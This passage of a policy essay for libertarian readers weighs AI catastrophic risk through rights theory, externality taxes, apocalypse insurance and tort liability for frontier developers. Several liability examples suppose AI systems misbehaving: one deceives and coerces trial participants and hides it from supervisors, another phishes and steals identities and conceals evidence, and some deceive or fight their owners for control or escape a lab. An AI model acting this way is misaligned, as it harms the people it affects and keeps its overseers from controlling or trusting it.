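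Smith, in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, replied that Zwolinski had confused threats with accidents. Smith argued that pointing a revolver at someone's head is a threat however many bullets it holds, even none, while car and plane crashes are accidents whose risk people can avoid. "If you don’t wish to assume the risk of driving, then don’t drive," Smith wrote, and anyone afraid of falling planes should move.

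Smith is right that intent matters, and the revolver is a poor analogy for a company that doesn't intend to harm anyone. His advice about moving is less helpful here, because nobody can move away from an engineered pandemic.

In another reply to Zwolinski, a writer in Mises Wire argued that convention can settle which risks count even if nature does not. This is a reasonable answer for driving, where people have had more than a century to work out which risks they will tolerate. Frontier AI has no settled convention yet, so someone would have to start one.

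### One model at three probabilities

Suppose a company is about to train a model that it believes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population. The table shows how each writer would probably judge this case and two others, in which the chance is 1 in 10 and 1 in a billion.

| | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person's chance of dying | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
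| Expected deaths | 80 million | 800,000 | Fewer than one |
| Mill | Society may stop it | Society may stop it, after weighing the benefits | Leave it alone |
| Rothbard | Nobody may stop it yet | Nobody may stop it yet | Nobody may stop it |
| Nozick | Ban it and owe the company nothing | Probably the same | Allow it |
| Friedman | Stop it, unless stopping it does more harm | Depends on the benefits and the alternatives | Allow it |

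Rothbard's answer is the same throughout because his test does not depend on probability. The company has begun no overt act against anyone. If the model later attacks somebody, the victims may defend themselves or hire others to defend them, and may then demand damages. The company's own estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would not help an accuser much, since it leaves far more than a reasonable doubt that the disaster will happen. A follower of Rothbard might accept intervention if disaster were nearly certain, because the threat would no longer be "vague", but Rothbard's text doesn't clearly allow that exception.

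For Nozick, the body that protects people's rights could impose the ban, and it would need evidence of the danger, not of an attack. A risk of 1 in a billion gives it little basis for a ban, since he accepted that a small enough probability may dissipate the fear. The 1 in 1,000 case is harder. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is roughly an average American's chance of dying in a road crash in a year, and people live with that. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to impose "normal" risks of death on one another, since each gains the same freedom. But the country's drivers create the road risk together, and most people exposed to it drive or ride in cars themselves. In the AI case, a single company creates a similar risk, and hardly anyone exposed to it could train a frontier model in return.

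Several companies are also training models. If each model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster from a hundred models is about 9.5%. A society that allows every case in the middle column therefore ends up close to the first. Nozick noticed this problem with small risks in general. He thought it would be too strict to ban every act that adds to the total, but he had no method for choosing which acts to allow without a central authority.

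Friedman's approach requires counting the benefits. Lung cancer kills well over a million people a year, so a model that cured it could save more people than the 800,000 it would kill on average. But that comparison overstates the benefit of taking the risk if the company could train the model more safely and deliver the cure a year later.

Estimating the chance of disaster is also a problem under every approach except Rothbard's. A revolver's odds follow from its number of chambers, but nobody has trained a thousand such models and counted the disasters. If the company puts the chance at 1 in a billion and its critics put it at 1 in 10, the outcome of the dispute depends on who must prove their figure. Rothbard and Thierer would both put that burden on the critics. The case against the company is easier to make when its own documents put the chance at 1 in 1,000, because the critics can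 then rely on that figure.

### The neighbour with the poison

In an online forum debate about whether existential risk from AI could meet Rothbard's test, one commenter who favoured work on AI safety thought that it could not, because such a risk is by its nature "vague and future". The commenter also cited Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard who accepts the risks of nuclear power and planes flying overhead as legitimate. The commenter concluded that the strict theory of rights was too narrow, not that people should stop worrying about AI.

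Another participant tried to meet the test with an analogy about a neighbour named Bob. In the first case, Bob is planning to poison you. You overhear him discussing it, see a package of strychnine arrive at his house, and get hold of a diary in which he plans when to poison your food. At some point you may surely use force to stop him, although he hasn't touched you. In the second case, Bob stacks dynamite on his own land beside your house because he likes how it looks. In the third, he builds a nuclear reactor at home for research. He means no harm, but he trusts his own skill much more than you do. The commenter suggested that you may stop Bob whenever a reasonable person would be highly confident that his project is likely to cause you serious harm, and compared advanced AI to the reactor.

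The poison case is a strong objection to Rothbard. In his 1982 article, he quoted with approval the legal theorist Randy Barnett's view that an overt act must be "something more than mere preparation", and buying strychnine looks like preparation. On a strict reading, we might have to wait until Bob reached for the food before stopping him, which hardly anyone would accept.

The commenter's argument does less to justify stopping an AI developer. Unlike Bob, the developer has no victim in mind, so the case for stopping them depends mostly on the reactor example. In that example, the commenter relies on what a reasonable person would believe, a standard that Rothbard rejected as vague and subjective. The commenter admitted that such a flexible standard could be dangerous. The standard also requires a high probability of harm. A 1 in 10 chance might qualify if the harm is large enough, but a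 1 in 1,000 chance would not without some further argument about scale.

The commenter thought that individuals should take their evidence to third parties, ideally a court, rather than act against AI companies themselves. The commenter argued that an attack on a laboratory by a few people would discredit their cause, and that for now only persuasion could work.

### Which libertarians the argument can move

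Strict followers of Rothbard are the least likely to change their minds, because their objection does not depend on how great the danger is. An actual intrusion might persuade them, since breaking into somebody's computers is much closer to an overt act than training a model is. Even then, they would support the victim's claim against the company responsible, but not a rule for the whole industry.

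Libertarians who follow Nozick are easier to persuade. They accept that society may forbid an unusually dangerous process before it hurts anyone, so they only need to decide whether training a particular model is such a process. Classical liberals in Mill's tradition accept at least as much, and will mostly argue about how large the risk is and whether officials can measure it. Technology libertarians may resist rules when the risk of harm is 1 in 1,000, because Thierer's conditions for precaution include a high probability of harm.

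Libertarians who judge rules by their consequences can move furthest toward accepting safety rules. Friedman imagines that an asteroid will kill everyone unless he steals a $100 piece of equipment. He says he would steal it, and he believes most libertarians value rights highly but not infinitely. He also finds practical arguments much more persuasive than ethical ones, which suggests that a speaker with a mixed audience should probably spend less time on the definition of aggression.

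Even so, a libertarian of this kind can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose a rule. A participant in another forum discussion gave an example with invented numbers. In it, the chance of a good outcome is 10% without government intervention. Intervention allows more time and raises the chance of controlling AI to 20%, but three-quarters of those successes end in dictatorship, which leaves a 5% chance of a good outcome. Someone who accepts these numbers should oppose the intervention.

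## Catastrophic risk as a cost that developers do not pay

Some free-market readers care less about whether a risky model violates anyone's rights than about who pays if it goes wrong. A company weighs its own gains against its own losses. If a disaster would do far more damage than the company is worth, other people bear most of the loss, so the company will tend to take more risk than it would if it had to pay for all the damage.

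Dean Ball, who opposes almost all AI regulation, uses this argument to defend an exception for catastrophic risk. In Hyperdimensional in May 2026, he imagined a criminal using one of Anthropic's models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion. Even if a court held the company responsible for all the damage, its shareholders could lose at most $800 billion, and other people would bear the remaining $4.2 trillion.

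Suppose extra testing would cost the company $2 billion and lower the chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points (both figures are invented). Society would save $5 billion on average (0.1% of $5 trillion), which is more than the testing costs. But the shareholders would save only $0.8 billion, so they would lose money by paying for it.

Ball concludes that a company has "little incentive" to avoid such disasters if avoiding them is costly. That goes slightly too far, since the risk of losing the whole company is a strong incentive. But the incentive stops growing once damages reach $800 billion, so Anthropic's shareholders have the same financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion attack as a $50 trillion one.

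Extinction is a partial exception, because the executives would die along with everyone else. But each laboratory may expect its rivals to carry on if it stops. The Stanford economist Charles Jones described this to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory decides to stay in the race because it thinks that slowing down would change little and that it may be safer than the others.

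### Taxes and bargains

The standard remedy, proposed by the British economist A. C. Pigou, is to tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to outsiders. If a ton of waste does $30 of damage, the factory pays $30 a ton. A factory that can clean up for $20 a ton will do so, and one that would have to spend $50 will pay the tax. The government has to estimate the damage, but it doesn't have to tell factories how to operate. An Econlib writer complains that non-economists usually treat externalities as an excuse to ban or nationalize things, when the efficient solution is normally a tax or subsidy.

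Many libertarians prefer the economist Ronald Coase's answer, which needs no tax. Pierre Lemieux, writing for the Cato Institute in 2021, illustrated it with a paper mill upstream of a hotel. The hotel earns $5 million a year if the river is clean and $2 million if it is dirty, while the mill earns $1 million. If the hotel owns the river, the mill would have to offer at least $3 million for permission to pollute, which it can't afford. If the mill owns the river, the hotel can offer it $2 million to stop, which leaves both better off. The river ends up clean either way, and no official has to find out what either business earns.

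Lemieux concedes that bargaining is much harder when many mills pollute many hotels, because somebody has to find all the parties, agree on terms and enforce them. A frontier developer would have to bargain with about 8 billion people. If it needed everyone's permission, any one of them could refuse or demand a huge payment. If people instead had to pay developers to stop, each person would hope that others would pay, and anyone with enough chips could threaten to train a model just to get paid.

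The economist Carl Dahlman argued in 1979 that this kind of failure needs no correction. If people don't strike a bargain, he reasoned, the bargain must cost more than it is worth, so the externality is already at its best level. This may be right about a neighbour's ugly fence, but the lack of a bargain over AI shows only that 8 billion people can't negotiate one by one. A single charge might still be cheaper than either negotiating or doing nothing. It is harder to dismiss Dahlman's other point, that people who cite externalities simply assume the government can do better.

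Coase also noticed that victims can sometimes prevent harm more cheaply than the person causing it. The hotel, for example, might move upstream. If hospitals could stop most cyberattacks by updating their software, a charge on AI developers alone would miss the cheapest remedy. This objection applies much less to an engineered pandemic, and not at all to extinction.

### Soares's apocalypse insurance

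*Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023) proposes extending the idea of paying for harm to cover the end of the world. So8res is the username of Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Soares begins with ordinary liability insurance. If 100 people each own $1 million and each have a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, none of them could pay for an accident alone. If each puts $100,000 into a common fund, the fund can pay for the one accident they should expect. Soares argues that a person who takes such a risk without insurance keeps the gains and leaves the losses to the neighbours, which he considers a form of theft.

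Insurance does not work for extinction risk. An insurer would sell a policy against human extinction for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it. The developer would hold a valid policy, but the premium would give it no reason to be careful.

Soares would therefore require a developer that wants to expose people to a risk of death to pay each of them in advance. They keep the money whether or not the harm occurs. A more careful developer pays less, and one that cannot afford to pay everyone cannot go ahead.

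Several readers pointed out that the proposal isn't really insurance. It is closer to a Pigouvian charge paid to the people at risk, and closer still to the option Nozick thought fairest but far too cumbersome. Soares doesn't expect anyone to adopt the proposal. He would like people to enforce it by refusing to trade with companies that don't pay, but he doubts that the world can organise such a boycott, so he supports a shutdown of AI development enforced by governments. His aim was to show that a libertarian can object to AI companies' behaviour without giving up any principles.

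### The price of a risk

US agencies generally value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, 1,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death.

The table applies this figure to 340 million Americans. For comparison, the last column assumes a leading AI company with revenue of $68 billion a year.

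| Chance that the model kills everyone | Price per person | Price for all Americans | Company revenue needed to pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $3.4 billion | 18 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion | 50 years |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $34 trillion | 500 years |

A year's revenue would cover the charge for a risk of about 1 in 50,000. If the true risk is much smaller, the charge is an ordinary business expense. If it is 1 in 1,000, the charge is more than four times what Ball said Anthropic was worth, and is effectively a ban. Supporters can reply that prices are supposed to work this way, and that a builder who can't afford land hasn't been banned from building. But libertarians who oppose a pause should recognize that a charge could have the same effect.

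The $10 million figure also becomes unreliable as the risk grows. Most people would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, but hardly anyone would accept $5 million for a 50% risk. The figure is also an average, so a flat payment of $10,000 would not satisfy someone who wants $50,000. Paying each person's own price would bring back the holdout problem, so a workable charge means imposing the risk on some people who would refuse the payment.

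Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same $10 million to estimate how much society should spend on making AI safer. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. His calculation places no value on future generations. His main case assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year of US GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

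Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about two-thirds of the runs, it was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In the other third, it was zero because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

The calculation for the main case seems wrong, though. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. If so, it greatly overstates how much spending his assumptions justify, and the simulations have the same problem. The simpler figure of $100,000 per person doesn't depend on the model.

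Even as it stands, Jones's model puts optimal spending on reducing the risk at zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same. This is compatible with a price of $3.4 trillion, because the price is what a developer would owe for creating the risk, while Jones estimates how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk once somebody has created it. If safety research achieves little, it may be worth spending nothing on it, and a developer could avoid the charge only by not training the AI model.

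### Practical objections to a charge

Someone has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and the charge rises in proportion to that estimate. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for existential risk, depending on the question. One commenter on Soares's proposal used a forecast of 0.38% by 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, and arrived at a charge of roughly $100 billion a year. Valuing the world at $10 million for each of 8 billion lives instead would make the charge nearly forty times larger.

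Soares suggests prediction markets, in which people bet money on what will happen. These have the same flaw as ordinary insurance, because nobody who bets on extinction would be alive to collect. They should work better for a large cyberattack, because people would still be alive to settle their bets.

Estimates of what a disaster cost can differ widely even after it has happened. Lemieux mentions two serious studies of what the 2010 BP oil spill cost vacationers, which put the figure at $661 million and $17.2 billion. If economists can differ by a factor of 26 about a past oil spill, an official estimate for a future AI model will be very easy to dispute and easy for companies to lobby over.

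A government could instead tax something it can measure. Jones asks whether it should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and spend the money on safety research. This would be much easier to administer, but it would discourage computing in general, including uses such as weather forecasting. It would also do little to reward safety, because a company that tests carefully would pay as much per chip as a reckless one. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, similarly conclude that policymakers must match each tax to a specific harm.

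Who collects the money matters a lot to this audience. Pigou's tax goes to the government, which need not give any of it to the people at risk. Faivre and Cen list funding regulators and redistributing AI's gains among the possible uses of an AI tax, and many libertarians would oppose it for that reason. Sending the money straight to citizens, as Soares proposes, avoids some of these objections. But voters who receive a yearly cheque from AI companies may become reluctant to see the risky work stop.

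Foreign developers are a harder problem because if the United States charges its own companies and China does not, some of the work will move, and Americans will still face much of the risk without receiving any payment. Broughel warns that restraining well-intentioned companies could give rogue states and criminals an advantage, which could increase the danger. The United States would still be justified in charging American companies for any risk they add. But if a foreign laboratory would train a similar model six months later, the added risk may be much smaller than the total risk, and the charge should be reduced to match.

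A fair charge would probably also credit developers for benefits to outsiders. Customers already pay companies for part of their models' value, so the credit should cover only the benefits companies can't charge for. These could be large. An AI system that prevented 340,000 of the roughly 3 million American deaths each year would save as many lives as a 0.1% risk of killing every American would take on average. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates.

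But credits for future benefits would be easy to abuse. Soares would let companies pay partly with a share of the value their technology creates. The commenter who calculated the $100 billion bill pointed out that OpenAI could, without changing its behaviour, promise humanity 91% of the universe instead of 90% and claim to have paid in full. Granting the credit only after the benefit arrives would prevent this, but the company would then have to find the money in advance.

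### Why politicians may neglect the risk

The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, believes that AI exposes almost every weakness of markets at once. He starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbours can probably reach an agreement with the baker. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, the residents need a government to step in, and governments in rich countries have handled this fairly well. Pollution that crosses borders requires countries to cooperate, which they do badly. Miller thinks AI is even worse, because the profits come now, the harm may come much later, and experts disagree about whether it will come at all.

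Miller doesn't expect politicians to correct the problem. A homeowner selling this year still has a reason to fix a roof that will fail in ten years, because buyers will pay more for a sound one. Politicians can't sell their share of the country's future when they leave office, and a single voter has little reason to study a distant danger. His example is the US government's benefit programs, whose long-term costs keep growing while politicians put off dealing with them.

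Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, makes a similar argument in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). It is hard to win votes for preventing a disaster, because if the safety measure works, nothing happens. Leigh adds that every country benefits when any country reduces the risk of extinction, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

This argument should appeal to readers who know public choice theory, since it assumes that politicians look after themselves. But it weakens the case for a charge, because the same short-sighted politicians would have to set it. Miller suggests letting AI companies agree to slow down, which antitrust law normally discourages. He admits that this could make them dangerously powerful. The agreement would also do little about companies that stay out of it.

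### Whether everything is an externality

Many libertarians distrust the concept of externalities because almost anything can count as one. Lemieux's example is a large cross on a Christian's lawn, which sends unwelcome light to the atheist next door. In *Externalities*, the law professor Alexander Volokh notes that some people's happiness depends on living in a drug-free world or on whether anybody develops the Grand Canyon, so someone who offends them by using drugs or building a hotel in the canyon imposes an externality on them. Volokh explains that libertarians are therefore reluctant to treat an externality as sufficient grounds for intervention, even by an ideal government.

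This is a good reason to reject the bare claim that AI has externalities and the government must therefore act, but a weaker reason to reject the claim about catastrophic risk, which passes some fairly strict tests for an externality. The economists Donald Boudreaux and Roger Meiners argue that a spillover isn't an externality if people expected it when they made their choices. Someone who buys a house near an airport, for example, pays less because of the noise and so has already been compensated. Nobody has received similar compensation for the risk of a catastrophe from frontier models.

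The usual definition also excludes harm that works through prices. When a more efficient firm takes customers from a less efficient one, economists generally don't count the loss as an externality. Most job losses from AI would fall into this category, while a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital would not. A speaker addressing this audience should therefore probably leave jobs out of the argument.

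The claim still needs evidence of cause and effect. In the discussion of Soares's proposal, one critic asked what would stop someone from banning homosexuality because God might punish the city with a hurricane. Others answered that people who litter usually agree that litter hurts wildlife, whereas the hurricane claim depends on a cause that the accused person denies. They thought courts would have to settle such disputes. AI-assisted cyberattacks are now close to the litter case. Extinction still falls between the two cases, since many experts take it seriously but a sceptic can reasonably ask how anyone calculated the amount on the bill.

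## Making AI developers liable in court

To charge developers for a risk, an official has to price it before anything has gone wrong. Under liability, a company pays only after someone has been hurt and proved it in court. No agency writes a rulebook, nobody needs permission to train a model, and a company whose models never hurt anyone owes nothing. Most libertarians already think people should pay for the harm they cause, so they give up less by accepting liability than by accepting most other rules.

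In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for liability in terms that suit this audience. Regulators need some agreement about how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible rules, and experts disagree enormously. Courts don't need that agreement because they can wait until someone is harmed. Companies also know their own models better than any agency does, and a company that expects to pay for accidents will use that knowledge to prevent them. Finally, a stranger whose identity an AI agent steals can't put pressure on the company by switching to a rival, as an unhappy customer can.

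How much a free-market audience will support liability depends on what the term means. It can mean ordinary negligence, which courts already apply to AI companies and which Chisholm relied on in arguing against new rules. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Daniel Lyons, American Enterprise Institute, 2025) opposes special liability laws for AI but would hold organizations accountable for negligence, fraud and discrimination whether a person or a machine did the damage.

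Weil proposes something much stronger than ordinary negligence. Under his scheme, a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, pays extra for a disaster that could have happened but did not, and may have to buy insurance before releasing a model. Free-market readers accept ordinary negligence far more readily. A speaker who says only that AI companies should be liable will probably get agreement to ordinary negligence, and may lose the audience's trust if it turns out the speaker meant Weil's scheme.

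### How far negligence reaches

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Some states may decide that AI models are products, which would subject developers to stricter rules, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

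Weil thinks negligence is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done just as well. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the model at all.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts sometimes do find it negligent to sell a product at all. In 2014, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages by telling a jury that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and he found no AI company that had tried this defense. He seems right about juries, because saying that it released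 a model without knowing what it would do does little to show that a company was careful.

Negligence law also rarely covers purely financial losses, a gap both men want to close. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anybody, because the agent is not a legal person and the developer owed no duty to prevent that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan would have judges extend the developer's duty of care to conduct by an AI that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

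Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for similar cases. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent does so by sending phishing emails, stealing identities and hiding the evidence. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that a human who did this would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the agent's conduct. The developer would then pay. A reader who agrees with Lyons should find this bill easier to accept than most AI laws, although victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

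### Weil's scheme, step by step

Weil first proposes extending strict liability to frontier AI. Courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and stay risky even when everyone is careful. Examples include blasting and, as Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, keeping a pet tiger. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, from Tech Policy Press, makes the same proposal for advanced AI and also compares it to nuclear waste.

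Courts may not agree. They have generally refused to apply this category to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Ramakrishnan adds that an activity can drop out of the category once it becomes common, and several companies will soon have models with dangerous abilities. A legislature could avoid both obstacles by declaring that strict liability applies.

Strict liability alone can't make a company pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the company has. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes adding punitive damages for near-misses. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the company pay for having risked the catastrophe as well as for the accident.

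Suppose a company releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. That decision costs other people $1 billion on average, and no company could pay for the disaster. The same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $100 million accident, which the company can afford. If the company pays only for the accident, it expects to lose $10 million, about 1% of the total harm it risks.

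To make up the difference, courts have to collect $1 billion on average from an accident that happens one time in ten. The punitive damages must therefore be $10 billion:

$1 billion ÷ 1/10 = $10 billion

The company now expects to pay a tenth of $10.1 billion, or $1.01 billion, which equals the harm it imposes on others. It will therefore remove the flaw if doing so costs $500 million.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. But this calculation charges the company for the full risk only if the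 harm to participants was certain. If that harm had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the company would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To charge for the full risk, the court would have to award each participant $200 million.

Awards this large would face legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The $10 billion award is 100 times the compensation, and the $20 million in Weil's example is 200 times. Weil says state courts or legislatures could change the rules on malice, but a statute might not overcome the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

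Libertarians can also object to the size of the award. Rothbard's followers support compensation because it restores what the victim lost. The $10 billion restores nothing, since the disaster did not happen, and most of the people the company endangered get none of it.

In the last step, a legislature would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A company that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not release the model. Weil wants a cautious insurer involved because some developers may underestimate the danger. He admits that this is partly a rule imposed before any harm occurs. To a technology libertarian, it is a requirement to get permission from an insurer instead of an official. That is better in one respect, because a developer can try another insurer. But several states, including California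 and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change that too.

Robin Hanson, an economist with strong free-market sympathies, proposed something similar about a year before Weil. He called it "foom liability" in a 2023 essay, after the slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it. He suggested strict liability for certain harms from AI, with damages that multiply for each warning sign in the case, such as an AI deceiving people, fighting its owners for control or stealing property. If each sign doubled the damages and a case had four of them, the company would pay about sixteen times the harm. Weil compares the two proposals in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Under Hanson's version, no jury has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so a company can predict its bill more easily. But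 the multiplier is arbitrary, and nothing ensures that it matches the risk.

### When nobody can pay, or nothing happens first

The $10 billion award works only if the company can pay it. A start-up worth $1 billion would expect to lose at most $100 million, about a tenth of the harm it risks. A company worth $800 billion, as Anthropic was in May 2026, could pay. But if the disaster were ten times as likely and the accident a tenth as likely, the correct award would be $1 trillion, more than even Anthropic could pay.

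Required insurance helps with the start-up, because the insurer would have to cover the $10 billion. It doesn't help if no warning accident comes before the disaster. The company can then lose money only from the disaster itself. If it is worth $800 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, its expected loss is $80 million, while the expected harm is still $1 billion. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if companies and insurers expect few warning accidents, though he sees no strong reason to think this likely.

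A company could also make the accident rarer without making the disaster any rarer. Suppose it trains the model to avoid the embarrassing behaviour that causes small accidents, and the chance of one falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. If courts still award $10 billion, the company's expected bill falls from $1.01 billion to $101 million. It would pay hundreds of millions for this training, although the training reduces the expected harm to the public by only $9 million. A court could correct this by raising the award to $100 billion, but it would have to know how unlikely the accident had been. Weil accepts that this mismatch could occur.

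He also says that American courts can do little about a Chinese developer unless China enforces their judgments, and that private lawsuits matter less if governments nationalize AI. Some harms, he adds, have no traceable cause. If Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and an OpenAI model then hurts someone, no court will make Meta pay.

### Whether lawsuits discourage safety research

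Ramakrishnan is an interesting critic of liability for this audience because he used to favor it. In 2024, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He has since written that "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging" and that liability alone is inadequate, and in some ways perverse.

Ramakrishnan worries most that lawsuits punish companies for investigating the dangers of their own products. If a developer tests a model and finds that it can help with cyberattacks, a plaintiff may later use the results to prove to a jury that the model caused an attack and that the company knew about the danger. A developer that never ran the test can more easily deny both claims. Knowing about the danger can also lead to punitive damages. For decades, makers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive to avoid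 testing, but regulators make them test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because the public depends so heavily on the companies to find out what their models can do.

The fear of lawsuits can also push a company towards publishing a model's files, which is the riskier kind of release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers may have records showing that a criminal used it. Once the files are public, a victim will find it much harder to prove which model the criminal used.

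Weil's punitive damages would probably make this worse. In the earlier example, a company that estimated the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 in its own documents owes $10 billion. If it had estimated 1 in a million, it would owe $100 million. That difference would give its general counsel a strong reason to discourage anyone from writing down an estimate. An insurer that refused to sell a policy without careful testing would create the opposite incentive.

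Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works worse than negligence when a disaster could bankrupt the company. In one of his examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, in which case it would owe nothing.

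He also gives a more detailed example, in which the disaster would do $200 billion of damage and the developer has $5 billion. The table shows the average cost of each level of safety spending, counting the spending, the expected damage and the expected court award.

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Cost to society | Cost to developer, strict liability | Cost to developer, negligence, if courts require $50 million | Cost to developer, negligence, if courts require $200 million |
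|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Society is best off if the developer spends $200 million. Under strict liability, the developer spends $10 million, because that costs it the least. Negligence does better if courts require $50 million, because the developer will spend that much to avoid owing damages. But if courts require the full $200 million, the developer spends only $10 million and risks having to pay damages. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the most expensive measures, but these figures don't support that. They do support his broader conclusion that no liability rule works well when the possible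 damage is forty times what the company owns.

Liability can make a company more reckless after an accident. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment in two years has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection."

Ramakrishnan considers fixes that would still rely mainly on liability. A legislature could increase damages if the developer had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. It could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Someone who wants as little regulation as possible might well stop there. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, and private firms or officials to check that they do.

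### Weil's reply to the case for regulation

Weil had already answered an earlier version of this argument. In 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI. Weil replied that regulators face the same problem as juries, but must face it before anything has failed. To decide how strict a rule should be, an official must guess how likely a disaster is. A jury at least knows how one particular system failed and can hear experts from both sides.

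He also argued that rules get companies to adopt known safety practices but give them little reason to invent better ones. That matters because nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A company that must pay for any harm its systems cause gains from any new method that works, even if regulators don't know about it. This is a good argument for strict liability over both regulation and negligence, as long as the company can pay.

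The three critics had suggested copying the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. Weil rejected the cap. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators can require it and the public can bear the remaining risk. But he thinks frontier AI developers and their insurers should bear the worst risks, because they are the ones who might find ways to reduce them.

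None of this addresses the worry about companies that avoid looking for evidence, which Ramakrishnan developed at length two years later. On that point, the critics of liability have the stronger argument so far.

### Free-market objections

American law has generally shielded railways, power companies and telephone networks from lawsuits over what their customers do, and Dean Ball wants similar protection for AI developers. In Hyperdimensional in 2025, he compared an AI model to a magic spring. People have the minds of apes until somebody finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, fences it off and sells the water. Ball thinks it would be absurd to make the seller pay for everything anybody ever does with human intelligence, and that nobody would stay in the business if the law required it.

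The analogy works for ordinary misuse but less well for a model's own behaviour. A developer trains its model and decides what it will refuse to do, whereas the man at the spring did not design the water. Water also does nothing until somebody drinks it. Ball allows for this, writing that if a model xAI was testing internally escaped and began to scam people, xAI should be liable for the harm.

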